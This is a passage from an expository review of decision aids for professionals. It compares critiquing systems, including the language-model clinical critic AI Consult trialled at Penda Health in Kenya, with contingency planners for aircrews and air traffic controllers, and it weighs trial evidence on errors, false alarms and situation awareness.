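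False alarms could greatly reduce the attention pilots give to warnings. A pilot who has checked three warnings and found two groundless has some reason to check the next one less carefully. Each false alarm also takes time to check and may lead the crew to abandon a sound plan. Trials are needed to measure how often people override critiquing systems, but frequent false alarms could give them a reason to.

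Designers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but the critic will then miss more faults. Suppose a stricter version of the critic catches 70 per cent of faulty plans and flags only 2 per cent of sound ones. It gives 35 true warnings and 19 false ones, so 65 per cent are right, but it misses 15 faulty plans instead of 5. If crews act on every warning, the original critic is better, because they fix 45 plans instead of 35. But if they heed warnings only about as often as the warnings are right, they'll fix around 14 plans with the original critic and 23 with the stricter one. So designers need to consider how people respond to warnings, as well as the critic's accuracy, to choose the threshold well.

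This goes against how designers have often built critics. Robbins explains that they write critics to be pessimistic, flagging potential problems without having to prove they exist. That is reasonable for a software designer, who can look at a list of comments when it suits them, but it seems much less so for a crew with half an hour of fuel to spare.

The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which plans are faulty. Agreement is easy for the fuel reserve, but often it isn't, and a comment that one doctor considers a false alarm could be useful to another. When three surgeons reviewed the same trauma cases for Gertner's project, most of the errors they listed were noted by only one of them, and no two ever agreed on an error of timing. The surgeons weren't told to list every error, so this probably exaggerates their disagreement. In a later comparison on 97 real treatment plans, TraumaTIQ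 made 70 per cent of the comments that at least two of three experts had made, but only 48 per cent of those that a single expert had made.

The absence of a warning is also informative. In the original example, the critic displays nothing for 860 plans, of which only 5 are faulty. When no warning appears, the chance of a fault therefore falls from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent, so a crew has good reason to feel reassured. The danger is that they stop checking their own plans.

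Suppose crews without a critic recheck their plans and find 60 per cent of the faults, which leaves 20 faulty plans in 1,000. With the critic, they stop rechecking. If they act on every warning, only the 5 faults it misses remain, and the critic is clearly worth having. But if they dismiss half of the warnings unread because so many are false, another 22 or 23 faults remain. That makes about 28 in total, more than the 20 left without a critic.

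The missed faults will also tend to be the kinds that the critic has no rule for, and those may be the ones that most need a person's judgement. ATTENDING made this problem worse by praising any part of a plan that hadn't triggered a criticism. Its developers wanted a friendlier tone, but the praise could make a gap in the program's knowledge look like approval. A cockpit critic could instead keep a short list on the screen of what it checks. If the list had only "fuel" on it, the crew would know that they still had to check the weather at B.

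## What trials of critiquing systems have found

Few researchers have tested critiquing systems on professionals doing their own jobs. The early trials involved blood-bank technologists, and the recent ones mostly involve clinics. A critiquing system combines three features that could each help. The person commits to an answer first, the machine comments on that answer, and the machine may withhold its own solution. The trials' results are hard to compare because some trials vary one of these features and others vary several at once.

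### The blood-bank trials

Before a transfusion, a technologist has to find out whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donated red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells, rules out the antibodies that should have caused a reaction but didn't, and works out which of the remaining ones explain the results. AIDA, the antibody identification critic described in the previous section, checked for mistakes while technologists did this on a computer.

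Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave four cases to two groups of medical technologists, one with a critiquing system and one with no decision support. The group with the system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005). Both groups worked out their own answers, so the improvement probably came from the system's comments and not from having to commit to an answer.

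AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover one of the four cases. In the flight-planning study, some pilots followed their tool to a poor route in this situation. The technologists with AIDA, however, tended to do better on the case than those without it. Guerlain and colleagues call this a trend, which normally means that it was not statistically significant. They thought the technologists could judge the computer's comments because they were doing the analysis themselves. AIDA may also have helped by catching slips in routine steps, which a critic can do even when it doesn't have the knowledge to solve the whole case. One case is little evidence of how people would do with other gaps in a critic's knowledge.

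The larger limitation is that the comparison group had no support, so the trial can't show that critiquing is better than recommending. It shows that a good critic can be much better than no aid, but an aid that displayed its own diagnosis might have reduced errors just as much, at least on the cases it could solve.

A second experiment by the same group comes closer. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, which dates from the 1990s but was published online later, compared two roles for the computer. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis on request. In the other, technologists completed every part themselves and the computer critiqued their work as they went. Thirty-two certified technologists took part, and the version that did parts of the work led to 29 per cent more errors than the critiquing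 version.

This is the most direct evidence that critiquing beats automation, but it comes from a small pilot study. The 29 per cent is most naturally read as a relative increase, not a rise of 29 percentage points. If so, the effect is modest and hard to establish in a study this small.

The automated version also did not propose a diagnosis. It carried out intermediate steps for the technologists, so they had less reason to look closely at the reactions. The experiment supports having people do the intermediate reasoning themselves, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a machine lists complete answers for them to choose from.

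### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

Abaluck, Pless, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that researchers typically evaluate language models in medicine retrospectively. The trials at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, are an exception. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Since January 2025, Penda has had a critic called AI Consult that runs in the background during visits. When the clinician moves to the next section of the patient's record, the software sends the record so far to a language model. The trials used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

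AI Consult's model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change the plan. AI Consult is therefore a critiquing system that usually includes a suggested fix with its warning.

Penda had to work out when to run the check. It first considered doing so when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits.

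*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda assigned the tool at random to half of the clinicians in each clinic, which makes the comparison much stronger than the paper's label, "quality improvement study", suggests. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written record, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

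The table covers the main period, 1 March to 18 April 2025. The study reported the reductions, and the two columns of error rates are calculated from them.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, no critic | Visits with an error, with critic | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | About 28% | About 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Ordering tests | About 35% | About 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
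| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | About 57% | About 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The critic prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, but half of the visits still had a treatment error. The raters may have been strict, and they agreed only moderately on what counted as an error.

Visits also took longer with the critic: the median was 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. If those medians represent the average visit, clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided, though that time also helped them avoid other errors. Visits were longest where the tool had run many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to it.

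The size of the benefit is uncertain because raters saw only what clinicians wrote. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the critic and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would seem to improve if a warning prompted them to write it down. More complete notes could explain part of the large effect on history-taking, but they are a less plausible explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

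Language models' ratings of the same kind of records showed a 19 to 22 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had also prompted the changes, so clinicians had in effect been writing for a similar model. The doctors' ratings are the safer guide. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the authors work for Penda.

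Treatment and diagnosis errors were most common after a red check and least common after a green one. When the last treatment check was red, the raters found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits, compared with 54 per cent for yellow and 34 per cent for green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46, 35 and 21 per cent. For tests, error rates did not differ detectably by colour. A green tick meant a lower risk of error, but a clinician who took it as approval of the treatment would still have been wrong about a third of the time by the raters' standard. The red figures probably understate the quality of the warnings, because clinicians with the tool had already fixed some of the plans that deserved one.

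### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

In the same study, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the critic said about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured the effect on patients in a separate randomised trial at Penda, published as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

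Failure occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the critic and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the critic (95 per cent interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients had a clinician with the critic and 401 did not, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. This imbalance would distort the raw percentages if failure were more common at some clinics than others.

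Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect was plausibly between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. This range rules out a large benefit over two weeks, but not a modest one. Treatment failed less often than they had expected, so the trial had less power to detect a difference than planned.

The quality of care, as rated from records, did improve again. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher with the critic, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. The increases in the share of visits were smaller than these increases in odds. On more specific measures, the researchers found no difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, or diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved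 only a few dozen patients.

Several explanations could reconcile better plans with similar recovery. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so an unnecessary antibiotic rarely shows up as a failed treatment. The experts may have given higher ratings to fuller notes. The control group also had some exposure to the tool, because Penda's clinicians had been able to use the earlier version since February 2024 and the two groups worked side by side. The first explanation seems the most important for measurement, since it would apply to any critic in any job where most imperfect plans turn out fine.

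The extra consultation time mostly disappeared in this trial, with a median consultation of 11 minutes in both groups, possibly because clinicians did less in response to the warnings. Managers had pressed clinicians to respond in the earlier study, while Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives.

### When the critique is wrong

A critic can also turn a sound plan into a bad one. Neither of the Penda trials reported how many plans got better and how many got worse after the critique, which would be the obvious way to measure this. The evidence on harmful critiques comes from people who reviewed the tool's output.

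Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases soon after Penda introduced the first version. The team compared the notes before and after the critique and found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could assess. Even if that count is accurate, it is compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice of up to about 3 per cent.

In another review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the first version was still in use. They found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of encounters, although 99 per cent of the guidance on managing patients matched local guidelines. Penda's audit found no such cases among 99. If the true rate there had also been 7.8 per cent, the probability of that result would have been about 3 in 10,000, so the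 difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewers probably used different standards for harm, or the cases or the tool's instructions had changed in the meantime.

In the randomised trial of the second version, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92 per cent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 77 per cent of cases. If they were as likely to follow unsafe advice as safe advice, about 32 of every 1,000 red alerts would have pushed them towards something unsafe, and about 700 towards something sound. That ratio is favourable, but it assumes clinicians used no judgement about which advice to follow, and how well they judge this is the most important thing to measure.

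Korom and colleagues also examined 12 patient safety reports, which staff file when they suspect harm or a near miss, and found none in which the advice had created a new risk. In six reports, three from each group, a warning might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it and acted on it. These reports, from nearly 40,000 visits, could reveal frequent serious harm, but not whether the advice occasionally led a clinician to replace a good prescription with a slightly worse one.

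Clinicians gave examples of the milder kind of mistake. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything, including medicine. That clinician knew why the alert was wrong, but a less experienced one might have switched to tablets.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

It is easy to test the effect of committing to an answer first separately from critiquing, because the machine can give the same advice before or after the person answers. In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, which they called cognitive forcing. They asked 199 people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the computer's suggestion, some had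 to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation.

People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with the three forcing designs, taken together, than with explanations. But they least liked the designs that helped them most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Because the main result pools all three designs, it is only partial evidence for having people decide before they see a suggestion.

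A later experiment with professionals found a drawback to deciding before seeing an AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first did not take them any longer, but they tended to defend the answer they had already given.

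Deciding before seeing a machine's advice is usually presented as a way to preserve independent judgement. It does seem to do that, but people then resist good advice as well as bad. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and deciding first stops someone from following it in three of them. If deciding first also makes them reject correct advice in five of the other 90, they make two more errors than they otherwise would have.

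*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test with current kinds of AI. Seventy clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a language model set up to collaborate with them. In one version the model gave its opinion first, and in the other the clinician did. In both, the model then wrote a synthesis of where the two opinions agreed and differed, with comments on each. Only the order differed between versions, so all the clinicians saw the model's solution and received comments on their own reasoning.

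Clinicians scored 85 per cent on average when the model answered first and 82 per cent when they answered first, a difference that was not significant. They scored 75 per cent with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90 per cent, which probably explains why answering first didn't help the clinicians. When a machine is usually better than the person using it, someone who forms an independent opinion has few machine errors to catch and many correct answers to reject. The result might be different on cases chosen because the model gets them wrong, as in the flight-planning study.

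These findings suggest that a critic helps more through its comments than by making people commit to an answer first. The AIDA comparison also suggests this, since both groups reached their own answers but only one received comments. The order still matters for a critic, because it can't comment on a plan until someone has made one.

### Comments without a solution

The effect of holding back a solution is harder to isolate, because a comment often reveals the solution. Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger, in *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making*, use terms from earlier research to distinguish three kinds of guidance. Suggestive guidance recommends one or more courses of action. Informative guidance gives only relevant facts. Quasi-suggestive guidance makes no explicit recommendation, but the person can infer one from it.

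Many critiques imply a remedy. A warning that a patient's dose is double the maximum strongly implies that the dose should be lowered to the maximum or less, while "Landing fuel at B: 600 kg" leaves the crew of the circling airliner with several possible remedies. AI Consult makes its suggestion explicit by listing an action to consider.

Schemmer and colleagues propose an aid that works out its own answer but withholds it. For a bank officer deciding on a loan, the aid could highlight which facts about the applicant mattered most to its conclusion, show similar past applications and their outcomes, or describe the smallest change that would have altered its decision. They expect this to keep people engaged and protect their skills. In support, they cite a study by Parkes in which suggestive guidance led people to over-rely on the system and informative guidance did not. They also cite a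 study by Montazemi and colleagues in which suggestive guidance worked better on simpler tasks and informative guidance on more complex ones.

The three techniques differ in how much they reveal of the machine's decision. An officer who reads that an application would have succeeded with a higher income can tell that the machine would have refused it. Highlighting the important facts reveals less, but it will misdirect the officer's attention if the machine gives too much weight to the wrong fact. Unlike critiques, these explanations concern the machine's reasoning rather than the officer's.

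Reicherts and colleagues (2025) more directly compared recommending with commenting in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. Twenty-one people made investment decisions with two assistants based on language models. RecommendAI suggested what to do, while ExtendAI added feedback to reasoning that people had written out themselves.

ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions, while RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less effort. The study was small, so the difference in decisions could easily be chance. The assistants also differed in more than one way, because ExtendAI's users had to write down their reasoning before they received any feedback. The trade-off is still plausible, since someone who reads comments on a plan to buy shares may never consider bonds, whereas a list of suggestions might include them.

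The missing experiment would keep the first plan and the warning the same for everyone and vary only whether the warning came with a suggested fix. AI Consult would suit this trial because its software already produces the reason for a warning and the recommended action separately. Penda could show half of its clinicians both and the other half only the reason. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for withholding the solution rests mostly on indirect evidence, such as the finding that a proposed route swayed pilots who hadn't asked for one.

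### Warnings that people dismiss

Hospitals have used simple critiquing software for decades. It checks a doctor's prescription and displays an alert if the drug might interact with another one or the patient is allergic to it. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found override rates between 49 and 96 per cent. In *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled later studies of drug-interaction alerts and found a rate of about 90 per cent.

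This is the main evidence against critiquing systems from everyday use. A trial with a few dozen volunteers can show that people make fewer errors when they read a critique, but hospital staff may see dozens of critiques in a shift and stop reading them.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014), doctors overrode about half of all alerts, and reviewers who examined a sample of these overrides judged about half of them appropriate. A high override rate may therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that doctors ignore good ones, or both.

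The Kenyan results suggest that false alarms are not the only reason clinicians don't fully follow advice. In the randomised trial, experts considered 92 per cent of the advice with red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully only 20 per cent of the time, in part 57 per cent of the time and not at all 23 per cent of the time. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 72 per cent of cases.

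Some of the reasons were practical. Clinicians who wrote up their notes late sometimes received a warning after the patient had collected the medicine. Others asked that the tool recommend drugs and treatments that a clinic with limited resources would have. An expert reading the record later might not know about either problem.

Designers have tried several remedies, and the simplest is to interrupt people only for serious problems. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared a hospital that sorted its alerts by severity with one that displayed them all in the same way. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of the alerts at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100 and 34 per cent, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100 per cent reflects the block more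 than doctors being persuaded by the alerts.

A critiquing system that people can't overrule takes over part of the decision. Blocking a doctor's order works, but it can be dangerous when the doctor has a good reason for the order. In a randomised trial reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order after 57 per cent of the blocking alerts, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. But the block delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

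Penda responded mainly by adjusting alert thresholds and managing how clinicians used the tool. In early tests, the tool displayed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians there would not normally fill, so Penda relaxed the standard. It also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one alert set off another check, and made the software faster. Managers then began coaching clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions in each clinic, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

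At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. By the end, the figure was 20 per cent for clinicians who could see them and 40 per cent for those who couldn't. The reductions of 13 per cent in treatment errors and 16 per cent in diagnostic errors also came after the first month, in which the reductions were only 4 and 6 per cent and neither was distinguishable from zero.

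The coaching probably contributed, but it wasn't randomized, and the software had improved in the meantime. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to clear alerts, which they can sometimes do by adding a sentence to the notes, without improving the plan. But they can't only have been doing that, because the blinded doctors also saw fewer wrong diagnoses and prescriptions.

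### Awareness and learning

None of these trials measured situation awareness directly. The researchers counted misdiagnoses, rated records, scored answers or followed up patients, but never stopped the task to ask people what they knew about the situation. The claim that critiquing systems protect awareness is therefore an inference from the theory and from the fact that people do more of the thinking themselves.

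The nearest thing to evidence on awareness is what Penda's clinicians did before a warning appeared. At the start of the study, the first check of at least one part of the record was red in 45 per cent of visits handled by clinicians with the tool. That share fell to 35 per cent by the end, while it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent for clinicians without the tool. The improvement also appeared in the checks on the patient's history alone, so it didn't come only from earlier warnings in the same visit. Korom and colleagues interpret the improvement as learning.

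If clinicians were taking vital signs they used to skip, they were perceiving more of the patient's condition, which is an improvement in awareness at level 1. If they were only writing down what they already knew, their awareness had not changed. Asking them a few questions with the record hidden, such as what the patient's temperature was or which serious illness they had not yet ruled out, would help distinguish the two cases.

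Even a good result would apply only loosely to a cockpit. A medical consultation lasts minutes, the patient's condition seldom changes during it, and the clinician is never just watching a machine work. The crew of the circling airliner has to keep track of fuel and weather throughout the hold, including the long stretches when the critic displays nothing. The medical trials gave researchers no opportunity to observe whether people keep checking for themselves during such stretches.

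## How contingency planners work, and what trials of them have found

During a long hold, a critic may display nothing for half an hour because the crew's plan has no fault. A contingency planner lets the crew use that time to prepare for changes that would upset the plan.

Checking a finished plan for faults doesn't prepare a crew for events that disrupt it. Suppose the crew of the circling airliner plans to hold for up to 60 minutes and then fly to airport A if the storm hasn't cleared. They would land with exactly the required reserve, so a critic that checks the plan against a fuel rule would give no warning. But if A closes late in the hold, they won't be able to reach another alternate with the reserve intact.

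### From a plan to a time limit

A complete contingency planner would take the crew through six steps, starting with the current plan and ending with a prepared response.

| Step | In the holding case |
|---|---|
| The current plan | Hold for up to 60 minutes, then fly to A |
| An assumption it rests on | A stays open until the aircraft lands there |
| A change that would break it | The storm drifts over A |
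| Signs of that change | The storm's edge moves towards A on the radar, or A reports a shift in the wind |
| The last moment for a response | 30 minutes into the hold |
| The prepared response | Leave for B |

Listing assumptions is probably the hardest step, because people often don't notice they are making them. A planner can help by showing a standard list for each kind of plan. For a diversion, the list might include the weather at the alternate, the expected fuel burn, the flight time, and whether the airport has room for another aircraft. Like a critic's rules, the list will leave out anything its designers didn't think of.

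A warning sign helps a crew only if they know what it means. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an American Airlines flight that left St. Louis in 2007. Soon after take-off, a light showed that a valve in an engine's starter was stuck open. The pilots weren't sure what the light meant and did not open the checklist for it. When the engine fire alarm sounded moments later, it seemed to surprise the first officer, who had not expected a stuck valve to cause a fire.

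The last moment for a response depends on fuel. The longest the crew can hold before flying to an alternate is

(fuel on board − reserve) ÷ fuel burned per hour − flight time to the alternate.

Here the first part is (5,200 − 1,200) ÷ 2,400 = 1.67 hours, or 100 minutes of flying. A is 40 minutes away, which leaves 60 minutes for holding. B is 70 minutes away, which leaves 30.

The crew's plan therefore has a limit of 60 minutes, but their response to losing A has a limit of 30. The next table shows what happens if A closes during the hold and they leave for B at once.

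| A closes after | Fuel at that moment | Fuel on landing at B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 4,400 kg | 1,600 kg |
| 30 minutes | 4,000 kg | 1,200 kg |
| 40 minutes | 3,600 kg | 800 kg |
| 60 minutes | 2,800 kg | 0 kg |

In the second half of the hold, the crew depends entirely on A. If they hold for the full hour, they will land there 100 minutes after the hold began. So at minute 30 they need to judge whether A will stay open for another 70 minutes. If they doubt it, they could leave for B, or go to A immediately and land at minute 70.

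They also have to find out about the change in time to act on it. Suppose A issues a weather report every 20 minutes, and the crew needs five minutes to discuss a diversion and arrange it with a controller. If A closes at minute 21, the next report will come at minute 40, ten minutes after B has gone out of reach. The planner should therefore prompt the crew to ask a controller about A at minute 25, without waiting for the next report. The result fits on one line:

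> Check at minute 25: will A stay open until you land? Last departure for B: minute 30.

### Who writes the response

The planner described so far prompts and calculates, while the crew decides what to do. A design that filled in the whole table itself would be generating options, only earlier, because it would show the crew finished branches such as "If A closes, fly to B" and "If B closes too, fly to C."

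Generating the branches early gives the crew time to examine them, but the crew has less reason to do so because nothing has gone wrong yet. A bad branch could go unread until the crew needs it, when there is no longer time to check it.

The two designs are hard to distinguish in a simple case. With only two alternates, showing the crew the latest time they can leave for B more or less amounts to recommending B if A closes. The crew has more to decide if they can choose among several airports, or if they could also shorten the hold.

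Pilots disagree about what a cockpit system should leave to the crew. One pilot whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted the system to stick to hard facts, such as wind and fuel, and leave softer matters to the crew, such as which airport the airline would prefer. Another wanted the system to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify exceeding a limit. The first pilot's division suits a contingency planner well, because the calculations are tedious and easy to get wrong under pressure, while the crew is most likely to have information the software lacks on the softer matters.

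Many planners would include a what-if aid, so that the crew could enter "leave for B at minute 40" and see that they would land with 800 kg. A what-if question is usually about the crew's own actions, while a contingency is about something that might happen to them. Crews need both, because they can't choose a response to A's closure without knowing what each response would lead to.

### The argument from projection

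In their handbook on designing systems for situation awareness, Endsley and Debra Jones recommend what-if and contingency support because it exercises projection, the third level of awareness. To prepare for A's closure, the crew has to think about where the storm will be in an hour and how much fuel they will have by then, whereas someone watching an automated system can get by on the current readings.

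Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that pilots keep a backup plan ready even during normal flight. An aid that prepares contingencies would support this habit, so pilots would be more likely to use it, but it may also add less than the theory suggests.

The software may do the projecting for the crew, which weakens the argument. The 30-minute limit is a fact about the future, but a crew that reads it from a screen hasn't done the projection themselves. They would probably remember the limit better if they calculated it, but they might get it wrong. It seems best to have the software do the arithmetic and the crew imagine the change, though this gives them less practice at projection than doing everything themselves.

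Thinking about the future can also distract people from the present, as queuing boxes in advance may have done in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. A crew absorbed in planning for A's closure could miss an unexpected fall in the fuel reading. Preparing for one change might also make people look for its signs and overlook signs of other changes.

Even if planning ahead does not improve awareness, it moves some of the thinking from a busy period to a quiet one. Mosier and colleagues stress that crews in an emergency must quickly grasp their constraints, above all how much time they have, while still flying the aircraft and talking to other people. A crew that has already worked out its time limits has less to do during the emergency.

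Even so, having a response ready doesn't mean people will carry it out. The American Airlines crew had a checklist for an engine fire, but interrupted it several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were going back. This delayed critical steps, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine, and investigators concluded that the delay contributed to later failures in other systems.

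### Wrong forecasts and too many branches

The time limits depend on estimates of fuel burn and flight time, which can be wrong. If the aircraft burns 5 per cent more fuel than expected, the limit for B falls from 30 minutes to 25. A headwind that adds ten minutes to the flight would alone reduce it to 20, and both together would reduce it to 15. A planner should therefore keep recalculating the limits from the fuel gauge during the hold and alert the crew when a limit changes, because they may still be working from the old one.

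The weather forecast needs similar care. The crew must reach A, which is 40 minutes away, before it closes and before they start using their reserve fuel. If the forecast has the storm reaching A at minute 120, fuel is the tighter limit, and the crew can hold until minute 60. But if the storm comes half an hour early, A will close at minute 90, and they must leave by minute 50. A crew that held until minute 60 would arrive ten minutes after A closed, with only their reserve left.

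The obvious fix is to calculate the limit from the storm's earliest plausible arrival time, not its most likely one. The crew will then usually leave earlier than they need to, and will sometimes divert when ten more minutes of holding would have got them to their destination. The airline and the crew should decide how much caution is worth these extra diversions. A planner that treats the forecast as certain settles that question without showing them, and the flight-planning tool that Layton and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

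The number of branches grows quickly. If the destination, A and B can each be open or closed, there are eight combinations. If each could close in any of the next three 20-minute periods or stay open throughout, there are 64. Nobody can prepare for all of these during a hold, and a planner that listed them all would make the one that matters hard to find.

The number of responses grows more slowly than the number of combinations. The crew lands at the destination if it is open, goes to A if the destination is closed, goes to B if A is closed too, and needs another plan if all three are closed. These four responses cover all eight combinations. The last deserves attention because the crew is least likely to have thought about it.

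A planner can also leave out changes that the crew could handle when they happen. If B closes ten minutes into the hold, the crew still has 50 minutes to leave for A and can think about it then. If A closes at minute 28, they have two minutes. It makes sense to prepare for changes that leave little time between the first sign and the last moment to respond, if they are likely or dangerous enough to be worth the effort.

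Preparing for each problem separately can leave a crew with poor guidance when many problems occur at once. Mosier and colleagues describe a 2010 accident in which an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart soon after the aircraft left Singapore, and debris damaged many other systems. The aircraft's monitoring system listed actions that were sensible for each failure on its own, but it could not adapt them to so many failures at once. The crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to its alerts, and the listed actions often repeated ones they had already taken.

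The pilots eventually put the list aside and worked out which systems they still had. This let them form a plan, and they landed safely. The same change of approach would help the crew in the hold. They could ask a single question, "Which airports can we still reach?", regardless of what had closed or in what order. A display of the airports still within reach, like the constraint displays described earlier, could help them answer it without a list of branches.

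### Controllers with a what-if tool

The case for contingency planners rests more on this kind of reasoning than on controlled comparisons. Each trial described here tested some parts of a planner, usually together with other features, and none tested all six steps.

Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested a what-if tool for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration. Sixteen certified controllers, who had on average 15 years' experience, managed simulated traffic in pairs. In each pair, a radar controller directed the aircraft, while a data controller dealt with neighbouring sectors and helped the radar controller. They worked with light and heavy traffic and with three levels of automation:

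- With no automation, they had paper strips showing each flight's details.
- With limited automation, an electronic list replaced the strips and marked flights that the software predicted would come too close to another aircraft.
- With full automation, they also had a map of the predicted conflicts and a function called trial planning.

In trial planning, a controller enters a new altitude, speed or route for an aircraft, and the software shows whether the conflict would remain. The software looked 20 minutes ahead. It marked a conflict in red if it predicted that two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other, and in yellow if it predicted a distance between five and twelve. It did not suggest solutions, so the controllers had to find their own.

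Willems and Heiney write in their abstract that more automation lowered situation awareness, but their detailed results are weaker and more mixed. A "trend" in the table is a result that would meet the usual threshold for statistical significance but not the stricter one they set because they were making many comparisons.

| Measure | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Questions about the whole sector, such as which aircraft had not yet completed an instruction | Fewer correct answers with more automation (trend) |
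| Questions about the current situation of a pair of aircraft | Faster answers with full than with limited automation (trend); neither differed from no automation |
| Questions about the future situation of a pair of aircraft | None detected |
| SAGAT: each aircraft's next navigation point | Fewest correct answers with limited automation (trend) |
| SAGAT: projection | None detected |
| Controllers' ratings of their own awareness of possible conflicts | Lower in heavy than in light traffic, mainly with full automation (trend) |
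| Ratings by an expert observer | None detected |

With so many comparisons, a few trends would appear by chance. Also, the first ten controllers did not work under every condition, and Willems and Heiney filled in the missing results with averages. Among the six controllers who completed every condition, those in the radar position answered more of the questions about the whole sector correctly without automation, but this too was only a trend.

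Comparing limited with full automation is the best way to judge trial planning, though full automation also added the map. Controllers did better with full automation than with limited on two of the measures. Their awareness seems to have suffered most when a list alone replaced their paper strips. Unfamiliarity could explain much of the drop, because they had spent years using strips to build a mental picture of the traffic and had not trained on the new tool before the two-week study, which gave them two days of classroom instruction and one day of hands-on practice.

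The lack of any effect on projection matters most for Endsley and Jones's argument. If a tool for looking 20 minutes ahead improves any part of people's awareness, it should improve their knowledge of what will happen next. Willems and Heiney took the result as a sign that the controllers were still dealing with traffic from moment to moment. They thought experienced users might do better, which is possible, but their study provides no evidence of it.

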